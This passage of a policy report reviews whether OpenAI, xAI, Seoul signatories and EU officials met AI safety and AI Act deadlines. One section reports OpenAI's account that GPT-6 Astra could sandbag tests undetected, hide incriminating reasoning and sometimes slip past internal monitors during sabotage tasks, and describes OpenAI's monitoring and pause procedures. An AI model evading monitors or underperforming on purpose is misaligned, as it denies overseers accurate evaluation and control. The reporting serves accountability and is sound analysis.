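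On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment, but it gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the existing text dated from 2023. The claim about the text's age understates the 2025 revision, but OpenAI itself now wanted an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

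On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run it had been holding back. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and judged its safeguards good enough for release "under our Preparedness Framework". Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, still under version 2 of the framework, which was then 506 days old.

The expected update did not come before the event. If the event was OpenAI's confirmation on 1 September, the update was 95 days late on 5 December and still outstanding. If the event was Astra acquiring the capability, which must have happened before the August tests detected it, the update was at least four months late. Either way the score is "not met", although OpenAI had only stated an intention to make the update and had never quite committed to it.

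The instruction to halt development is firmer, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed it. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra; on 18 August, some training and testing was continuing because it met the new security requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. Under version 2, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard, and it does not have to publish them. OpenAI can argue that no halt was required because it had already written suitable requirements by the time it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

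A critic could reply that the halt should have begun on 7 August. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. On that approach, all further development of Astra should have stopped until the Critical standard existed. OpenAI has not published the date it considered the standard complete, so outsiders cannot tell whether work continued without one. The two-week training pause doesn't settle this, because OpenAI dates it to the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in and was responding to that incident.

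### Whether the August safeguards could replace an update

An update before the Critical level would have given OpenAI suitable safeguards in time and set the standard before the company had to judge a finished model by it. The August measures did much better at providing timely safeguards than at setting the standard in advance.

The safeguards were substantial, and their expense suggests that OpenAI wanted to do more than look careful. It isolated the environments in which models run code, encrypted copies of Astra, and required alignment tests before staff could use the model internally. Automated detectors inspected the model's internal activity as it produced each token, or fragment of text, and passed suspicious cases to more powerful systems that examined its reasoning and actions. If those systems found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they paged staff, who were expected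 to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI also reported better behaviour from the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems as a tempting shortcut. Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

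OpenAI disclosed a serious weakness in these results. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that it had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its detailed safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

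OpenAI may still have been right to release Astra, with several layers of protection and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. But monitoring was central to the August safeguards, and the model they were meant to contain was better at evading it. A Critical standard written in advance could have stated how reliably monitors must catch such a model and what OpenAI would do if they didn't. OpenAI had no such standard, so it decided how much the weaker monitoring mattered only once the model was otherwise ready to ship.

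The same problem affects the favourable numbers. Under version 2, the test for release is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, praised the new version's clearer structure but complained that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint applies to Astra. A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement on 59%, but OpenAI had published no figure that a Critical model needed to reach, so nobody outside the company can say whether a rate of 80% would have delayed the release.

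OpenAI's best defence is that it learned what to require from events it could not have foreseen in April 2025. Before the break-in, it mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. If it had written a Critical standard in 2025, the standard might well have included the same mistake. Anthropic gave up defining future safety levels for a similar reason. OpenAI also argues that the framework worked, because it led the company to test for Critical capabilities, strengthen its safeguards and delay parts of Astra's development. It cites a precedent from June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and it announced extra safeguards without issuing a new version of the framework.

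The defence explains why a complete standard didn't exist in 2025, but not why OpenAI published no interim one in August 2026. By 18 August, sixteen days before the release, OpenAI had defined new security requirements and could describe its monitoring rules in some detail. It could have put those into a short, dated version 2.1 and stated what results it would accept. Updates just before a launch are risky too, as Anthropic showed when it relaxed a security requirement eight days before the requirement first applied. But an interim version would at least have given outsiders a text to compare with the safety report.

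Critics of OpenAI have focused on whether the company was prepared. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) stressed that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. This matters for the event trigger because OpenAI could update the framework "before" a model became Critical only if it anticipated that the model would, and it reached its first conclusion about Astra within days of the test results. An update tied to an earlier event would have depended less on the company's foresight.

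Accounts also differ on who was available to do the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added that responsibility for biological and cyber risks had moved to senior staff in existing teams, so no single team had a full view of the risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said the leaders for all three risk areas reported to the head of safety. The accounts agree on much of the arrangement but differ on whether the team was disbanded. The reorganisation came too late to explain a review missed in April, if OpenAI did miss it. It might have slowed the rewrite, but no public evidence shows that it did.

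### The rewrite since September

OpenAI was still describing its new rules as unfinished 25 days after the release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The company offered initial guidelines and wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It didn't specify whether this would be the new Preparedness Framework or something separate.

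OpenAI has had time to revise other policies. Entries on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include a new version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research through to public release. Posts like these give outsiders useful information and may well describe stricter practices than version 2 requires. But they don't replace version 2, because OpenAI can describe different practices in its next post without the approvals that version 2 requires for changes to the framework.

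The yearly review due in April 2026 would have been a good time to deal with all this. OpenAI had released its first model with High cyber capability in February, so the next threshold was no longer remote, and the first warning about Astra was still almost four months away. OpenAI may have held no review, or it may have held one and either decided that the Critical standard could wait or begun a rewrite that it has yet to finish. The unfinished rewrite is less likely, because in August OpenAI attributed the changes to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results. If OpenAI had been required to publish a page of conclusions in April, it would have had to state whether it was ready for a Critical model.

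## The Seoul commitments and xAI: publishing a safety framework by an agreed date

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own yearly deadlines, but in May 2024 both also accepted a shared one. At the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted, they and fourteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the signatories had almost nine months.

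AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which also covers what a framework should contain. Each company is to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how it will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if it can't. "In the extreme", the company will not develop or deploy the model at all. Companies may change their approach later if they publish the changes and their reasons. The commitments are voluntary and set no consequence for publishing late.

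Four more companies joined shortly before the deadline. On 7 February 2025, three days before the safety frameworks were due, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed.

### Who published, and when

METR counted twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and this was still its latest count a year later. All twelve companies had signed the commitments in Seoul or joined afterwards. METR (2025) had counted the same twelve in March 2025, when xAI's framework was still a draft, so no other company was added in the next nine months.

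| Signatory | First framework | Score against 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Met before signing |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Met before signing |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | Met before signing |
| Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | Met, or late by at most 18 days |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Naver | By March 2025 | Met, or late by at most 49 days |
| Magic, Nvidia (joined 7 February 2025) | By March 2025 | Met, or late by at most 49 days |
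| xAI | Draft on 10 February 2025, framework on 20 August 2025 | Met late, lag 191 days |
| IBM | Only a summary of its existing AI governance | Not met |
| Samsung | Only a framework for AI that runs on its devices | Not met |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute | None | Not met |
| MiniMax, 01.AI (joined 7 February 2025) | None | Not met |
| Zhipu AI | Trackers disagree | Cannot be verified |

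The eight companies in the last five rows come from METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR lists Zhipu among the companies without a framework. But a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, records Zhipu's framework as published and partly in place (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2025). The two organisations may differ on what counts as a framework. If the other seven companies had still published nothing by 5 December 2026, they were 663 days late on that date.

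The commitments apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Some of these companies could argue that they build no such models and so have no severe risks to write about. But they presumably knew what they were building when they signed, and a page explaining why the commitments didn't yet apply to them would have been enough. METR offers a sample framework for developers that haven't reached the frontier.

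The count of twelve also makes the companies that published look more compliant than they were. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks, but not in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. That omission alone doesn't breach the commitments, which allow other kinds of threshold, such as estimates of risk. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI addressed the undertaking not to proceed by setting conditions for halting both development and deployment. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found that four of those six, all but G42 and Microsoft, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

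### xAI's draft and the missed update

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published something on the day of the deadline. It was an eight-page *Risk Management Framework*, marked as a draft, in which xAI (2025) wrote: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." That made the update due on 10 May 2025. Like OpenAI's "we expect to", "we plan to" only declared an intention, but this one had a date.

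The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it could not constrain anything xAI was about to release. According to training dates the company disclosed ten months later, Grok 4, its next flagship, had been in training since about September 2024. Of the models xAI listed, only Grok 4.1 began training after the draft appeared.

Ten days after the summit opened, xAI (2025) reissued the draft with the same three-month promise and a new exception, which let Grok answer otherwise forbidden requests if the information was easy to find, for example by an internet search. Counting from the second draft would move the due date to 20 May. A company can postpone a deadline that runs from "this document" by reissuing the document, so the date of the first draft is the better starting point.

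xAI did not publish an update by either date. On 14 May, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that The Midas Project had flagged the lapse. In July xAI released Grok 4. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) pointed out that the model had no system card, the safety report that developers normally publish with a major model. xAI published the framework on 20 August, 102 days late, along with a safety report for Grok 4 in which it acknowledged that the model had strong capabilities in biology and chemistry.

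xAI's delay therefore mattered more than Anthropic's three-day delay. For several weeks, the public could use Grok 4, a model with potentially dangerous knowledge, while xAI had no finished policy and no draft that covered it. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it was released. An update in May wouldn't necessarily have changed that, but xAI would have had to add safeguards before the release or break its own written policy.

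### What xAI filled in

| Subject | Drafts of February 2025 | Framework of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models in general |
| Dangerous knowledge | Six public benchmarks, each with "X%" as its threshold and an example figure | None of the six; the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test |
| Honesty | Lies in less than "X%" of cases on the MASK benchmark, "e.g. <50%" | Lies in less than half of cases |
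| The model's values | Four measures, such as a taste for power, all with placeholder thresholds | None |
| Attacks on the safeguards | Internal and outside testers "will" try to break them | Continual evaluation, with no promise of outside testers |
| An imminent catastrophe | xAI "would immediately notify" the police and other agencies | xAI "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted |
| Next update | Within three months | Continuous review, no date |

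The August framework by xAI (2025) was an improvement in two respects. It covered models already in use, and it identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which automatic filters would block the model's help. xAI worked out these steps with specialists from organisations such as SecureBio and RAND.

The draft's main gap was its thresholds, and xAI did little to close it. It filled in one of the eleven placeholders, the one for honesty, with the figure it had already given as an example. It dropped the other ten and added one new threshold. xAI states in the framework that it plans to add more thresholds, but gives no date.

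AI Lab Watch described the loss of the draft's thresholds as the biggest change. That is a little unfair, since most of them were only illustrations, and it wasn't clear whether they applied to a model before or after xAI added safeguards. It may matter more that xAI also dropped the draft's statement that safeguards were adequate "only if" the model's results fell within the thresholds. Under the August text, xAI will instead "balance various factors" when it decides on a release.

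The honesty threshold was also a poor test of the risk it was supposed to limit, that people lose control of a model. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to mislead. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. AI Lab Watch argues that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could easily pass such a test. The threshold was also lenient, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

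### The first model under the new rule

xAI broke even this limit almost at once. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the safety report for a new coding model, is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%.

In the card, xAI defended the release by saying that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that it didn't expect people to use the model much as a general assistant. A later addition to the LessWrong version of AI Lab Watch's critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes both reasons. The first has some force, but the second is weaker because a coding agent reads and edits files and runs programs on its own, so losing control of it is, if anything, a more practical worry than losing control of a chatbot. The framework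 did allow exceptions for some releases where "the expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks". But xAI's stated reasons were about low risk, and the exception is so broad that it could excuse almost any result.

xAI has updated its framework twice since, at intervals of 132 and 182 days. On 30 December 2025 xAI (2025) adapted it to a new Californian law. It kept both thresholds and repeated, word for word, its plan to add more, although it had added none. It also gave the staff responsible for each risk the job of auditing whether the company followed the framework.

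The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 borrows its terms from the EU's code of practice and contains no numerical thresholds. It refers to "risk tiers" without defining them, so outsiders can no longer compare a model's score with a limit. In other ways it is stricter. It adds large-scale manipulation to the risks covered, and it commits xAI to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and to proceed with development, sale or use only if the company finds the risks acceptable. That last commitment is closer to what xAI signed in Seoul than anything in its earlier versions. The framework itself is now subject to "periodic" review, with no deadline.

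xAI later published three versions of its framework in less than a year, so its record looks better than OpenAI's on dates alone. But it never added the extra thresholds it planned in August 2025, and by the following summer it had removed the original two.

### What outside trackers achieved

The governments that received the Seoul promises left others to check them. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not record which signatories kept their promises. Its update history has two entries, one for its publication and one for the addition of new signatories on 7 February 2025.

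The Midas Project graded the signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It judged content as well as timing, so companies that had published a document could still do badly. In a press release nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The ten included Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations got an F. The Midas Project found all the companies' risk thresholds vague and incomplete, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

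Grading content was sensible, because a company gets credit on a bare list just for having a document. A forum post from May 2024, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, had complained that people paid almost no attention to what such policies said or whether companies followed them. But a letter grade mixes a fact anyone can check with a judgement about quality that a company can dispute.

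Thirteen of the original signatories had no framework when they signed, and seven of them had published something by March 2025, counting xAI's draft. That is a good result for a voluntary promise. The Midas Project published its grades after the deadline, so most of the credit probably belongs to the summit, a fixed date when ministers and journalists would be paying attention.

The months after the summit are a better test of whether public trackers get companies to publish, and the results are poor. Nine signatories still owed a finished framework, and by December 2025 only xAI, and possibly Zhipu, had delivered one. xAI took another 98 days after the press reported its lapse. By then it was also being criticized for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, so it is hard to say what prompted it to publish. The test is somewhat unfair to the trackers, since the companies still without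 a finished framework in March were probably the least willing or the furthest from the frontier. Still, being on a public list of non-publishers doesn't seem to have prompted any of the others to publish.

Trackers have been much better at finding things out. AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI had edited its Grok 4 safety report a day or two after publishing it, removing a paragraph about tests by the UK's AI Security Institute but leaving the date unchanged. The Midas Project also investigated Google for its Watchtower. In February 2026 Google upgraded Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new tests after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the existing tests applied, then, when asked again, said that Google had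 run additional ones. Google had not volunteered this information, and people were already using the upgrade by the time it answered. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, so The Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

A tracker's findings depend heavily on how it gets its evidence. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's scorecard listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", drawing on the company's own survey response. Three months earlier, xAI had released a model that exceeded one of the framework's two numerical limits. AI Lab Watch discovered this by comparing two public documents, and The Information reported the finding in September in Drew, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

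That episode also suggests that trackers could backfire. The honesty limit was a bad measure of risk, but it was one of the few promises in any framework that an outsider could check against a published number. Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks so vague that it is hard to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. xAI made a checkable promise, broke it, got bad press for it, and within a year had a framework with no numbers. xAI's move to the EU code's format may fully explain the change, although the code itself asks for measurable tiers. But any company watching could reasonably conclude that vague promises are safer.

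The companies that stayed silent seem so far to have suffered mainly reputational harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last and gave it a failing grade. xAI did publish a framework, but it also failed and fell from fourth place to seventh, so the index gave companies little reason to think that a framework alone would protect their reputations.

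Some watchdogs have since turned to investors, who can impose financial costs that a nonprofit cannot. WIRED reported that several groups, including The Midas Project, had signed a letter warning that xAI's safety record could complicate the planned share sale of SpaceX, which had bought xAI. SpaceX's private valuation had risen to more than $1 trillion after the purchase.

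## The EU AI Act: the Commission's own deadlines and the postponed rules

The Seoul deadline that some companies ignored was voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is binding law and sets deadlines for officials as well as companies. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, needs to know whether the Act treats its product as high-risk, which technical standards it can follow and which national authority will supervise it. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, answers these questions only in part. It leaves the rest to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and to the member states, and sets deadlines for much of that work.

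The dates mattered because the rules were due to start in stages, and companies had less time to prepare whenever officials finished their part late. Under the original plan, as described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic* (2024), prohibitions on the most harmful uses would apply from 2 February 2025, duties for developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, most other rules from 2 August 2026, and rules for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because preparation was so far behind.

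### What officials owed, and when they delivered it

| Task | Who owed it | Due | Delivered | Score on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited uses | Commission | February 2025 | February 2025 | Met |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | Two standards bodies, at the Commission's request | April 2025, then August 2025 | First one in October 2026 | Rescheduled after the date, lag of at least 519 days for the first standard |
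| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Commission | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | Met late, lag 69 days |
| First yearly assessment of the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses | Commission | 1 August 2025 | 20 May 2026 | Met late, lag 292 days |
| National authorities | Member states | 2 August 2025 | Incomplete in May 2026 | Not met in full |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Commission | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 | Not met, 306 days overdue |
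| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision | Member states | 2 August 2026 | New date of 2 August 2027 | Rescheduled before the date |

Only the guidelines on prohibited uses came on time. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, including bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces. The Commission published its guidelines the same month, so companies had little or no time to study them before the prohibitions took effect.

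The code of practice was late, but the delay probably did little harm. The code is a voluntary guide to the duties of companies that build general-purpose models, and it appeared 23 days before those duties began. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commission can fine these companies only from 2 August 2026. That gave them more than a year to adapt before they risked a fine.

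Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that would enforce the Act. On 20 May 2026, 291 days later, the Commission wrote that these authorities were "still in the process of being designated". It didn't name the late states, so it's unclear from its statement whether the delay was widespread or confined to a few countries.

### Standards and the high-risk guidelines

The most consequential delays were to the rules for high-risk AI. These rules cover listed uses that can seriously affect people's lives, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and border control. They also cover AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, check data quality and keep technical documentation.

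A harmonised standard turns such duties into technical instructions, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Using a standard is voluntary, but if none exists, each company has to decide for itself what counts as, say, adequate data quality, and defend that decision to a regulator.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records the delays. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed. The first standard, on how a developer should manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

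The two-month extension did not help anyone trying to plan. The first standard came fourteen months after the new date, so the standards bodies must have been far from finished in June 2025. A realistic date would have been more embarrassing, but companies could have planned around it. As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself where standards are missing, but it sets no deadline for doing so. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they listed common specifications among the things that were late.

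The Commission was solely responsible for the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They were due on 2 February 2026, six months before the rules were due to apply. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, quotes Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, who told a parliamentary committee on 26 January that pending changes to the Act would give "a bit more time" for guidelines and standards. The Commission missed the deadline a week later, and then missed a second target. A spokesperson said it was revising the timeline so that staff could consider as much feedback as possible.

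The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, 106 days late. It first invited comments until 23 June, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a page on its help desk for the Act, lists 23 July as the closing date and formal adoption as still to come. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

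The Commission's wish for more feedback was a fair reason to take care, because small differences in wording decide which companies have to comply. In an example Mayer Brown gives from the draft, a tool that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a person could be exempt, while one that generates the qualifications itself would be high-risk. A hasty text might have misclassified thousands of products. But the Commission had already held a public consultation on the high-risk rules in June and July 2025 and received 547 responses. It then had more than six months before the deadline to write a draft and could have collected further comments on it in that time.

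The Act sets no regular interval for updating guidelines, so a revision depends on someone deciding that it is necessary. Member states can ask the Commission for an update, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (2024).

### The yearly assessment of the lists

The Commission has another duty that few people seem to have noticed. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, it must assess "once a year following the entry into force" whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need amending. It must submit its findings to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The review may change nothing, but it is easier to check than most of the company reviews because the Commission must submit its findings.

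The European Commission has published at least one assessment. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which it describes as the first of its kind, reached the Council on 20 May 2026. digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government notice, shows that the report was public by early June.

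The Act's first year ended on 1 August 2025, which makes the report 292 days late. The Commission seems to count in calendar years, since it wrote that its next assessment was "due in 2026". On that reading, the first report was 140 days late and the second is due by 31 December 2026. Article 112 sets no separate date for submitting the findings, so the Commission could argue that it made the assessment on time and only submitted it late. But the report cites a legislative proposal of 19 November 2025, so staff were still working on it well after 1 August.

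Much of the report was out of date when it appeared. The Commission had consulted member states in May and June 2025, and the 3,791 incidents it sorted from an OECD database had all been reported by 31 May 2025, almost a year before publication. It described the high-risk guidelines as still in preparation the day after it had published the draft. It also wrote that a more substantive evaluation of the prohibitions would be possible only after they had applied "for at least a year", although they had already applied for more than fifteen months. The Commission probably wrote most of the text in 2025 and revised it little before publication.

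The Commission's method was reasonably careful. To justify a new prohibition, a practice had to undermine fundamental rights or EU values in a way that no other EU law addressed. A new high-risk use had to pose a risk at least as great as those already on the list. The Commission found one likely gap, which was that the Act did not prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It marked several other uses for monitoring, including companion chatbots, financial scams, debt collection and political disinformation.

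The Commission was right about the gap, but its public report should have informed the decision and came too late to do so. According to digitalGOV, negotiators had agreed on 7 May to prohibit such systems, 13 days before the report, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission may well have shared its analysis privately with the negotiators before they agreed.

An assessment in the summer of 2025 could hardly have found much. The prohibitions were six months old, enforcement had not begun, and most member states the Commission consulted saw no reason to change either list. Just over a tenth of respondents to the public consultation wanted new prohibitions, and about a fifth wanted changes to the high-risk uses. But a short report with the same conclusion, delivered on time, would have alerted Parliament to the gap nine months before negotiators closed it.

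### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. According to the Commission's report under Article 112, the proposal would have applied the high-risk rules for the listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support tools were sufficiently available, and no later than 2 December 2027.

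Parliament and the Council kept the final dates in the Commission's proposal but replaced its "readiness-linked stop-the-clock mechanism" with fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for listed uses moved by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The legislators postponed the deadlines for companies after officials had missed their own. In the recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they blamed delays in providing standards, common specifications and guidance, and in establishing national authorities. They concluded that these delays put the effective start of the rules at risk and could raise costs so much that keeping the original date was not justified.

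The regulation postponing the rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old start date, so the score is "rescheduled before the date". According to Arthur Cox, a law firm, the agreement in principle dates from 7 May. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. For the eight months after the proposal, companies had to either prepare for a deadline that might be postponed or gamble that it would be. Those that spent money preparing for August 2026 did worse than those that waited, which is unlikely to encourage companies to prepare early for December 2027.

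The delay may permanently exempt some products. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its developer significantly changes the design afterwards. Under the original schedule, a hiring tool launched in March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now its developer can keep selling it after December 2027 without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers change software often, so many products will probably lose this exemption, but the rule still gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and put off major improvements.

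The Omnibus did not change other parts of the schedule. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. From that day, companies had to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot, although developers of content generators already on the market got four extra months to mark their output. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on these transparency duties on 20 July, 13 days before the duties took effect.

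The legislators also left the Commission's deadline for the high-risk guidelines unchanged at 2 February 2026. The amended Act delays the surrounding sections but expressly excludes Article 6(5), which sets that date. The Commission is therefore still in breach of its deadline, although companies have a new one, and the Act sets out no consequences for the breach.

### Whether the delay was justified

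Duball reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause because they lacked guidance and standards and were running out of time to prepare. The facts support them, because if the rules had started on 2 August 2026, companies would have had no harmonised standard, draft guidelines that were 75 days old and, in some countries, perhaps no authority to ask. Large firms can pay lawyers to guess what a vague duty means, but a start-up may leave the market.

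The legislators also mentioned delays in setting up the system for conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the rules. This part of their argument is weaker than it looks, because among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor. Developers of hiring tools and credit-scoring systems check their own products, so a shortage of assessors would not have stopped them from complying.

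Civil society groups argue against delay first on behalf of the people these systems judge. About 30% of the 3,791 incidents in the Commission's own analysis seemed relevant enough for a closer look, and a third of those fell in high-risk areas. That is roughly 380 incidents in seventeen months, though the database draws mostly on media reports from around the world. In one kind of case, an algorithm flagged housing benefit recipients as possible fraudsters, which led to needless investigations and violated their rights. People in that position will wait sixteen months longer for protection, though they had no part in the officials' delays.

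Late preparation also gave legislators an opportunity to revise other parts of the law. The Omnibus softened companies' duty to make their staff competent with AI, and they now only have to support such learning. It also cut some of the information that developers must register when they decide that a system in a high-risk area poses no significant risk. These changes had little to do with missing standards. The Omnibus also strengthened the Act through the new ban on intimate images and wider powers for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

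The delay will also make the Commission's reviews less useful. The Commission wrote in its first assessment that it needed practical experience to judge the high-risk list, and it will now have none before December 2027. The Omnibus did not move the 2 August 2028 deadline for a broader evaluation, which will cover whether the list needs whole new areas. By then the Commission will have eight months of experience with the listed uses and none with AI in regulated products, because the rules for those products start that same day.

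Since the Omnibus passed, critics have turned to enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was being criticised for its pace and resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for frontier models. The organisations argued that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

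By the spring of 2026 some postponement was hard to avoid, and officials were mostly to blame. But the EU could have started the duties for the listed high-risk uses in August 2026 and the fines a year later, instead of allowing sixteen months without any duties. It had taken this approach with general-purpose models, whose duties began in August 2025, a year before the fines. Companies would still have faced uncertainty, and some would have worried about lawsuits or demands from customers. But systems launched after August 2026 would have come under the law from the start, and the Commission would have gained experience for its reviews.

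### A readiness condition or a fixed date

Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would have started six months after the Commission declared the tools ready, or on 2 December 2027, whichever came first. The advantage over the fixed date was that protection could begin sooner. If the Commission had confirmed readiness on the day the Omnibus entered into force, the rules would have applied from 27 January 2027, ten months earlier than they now will.

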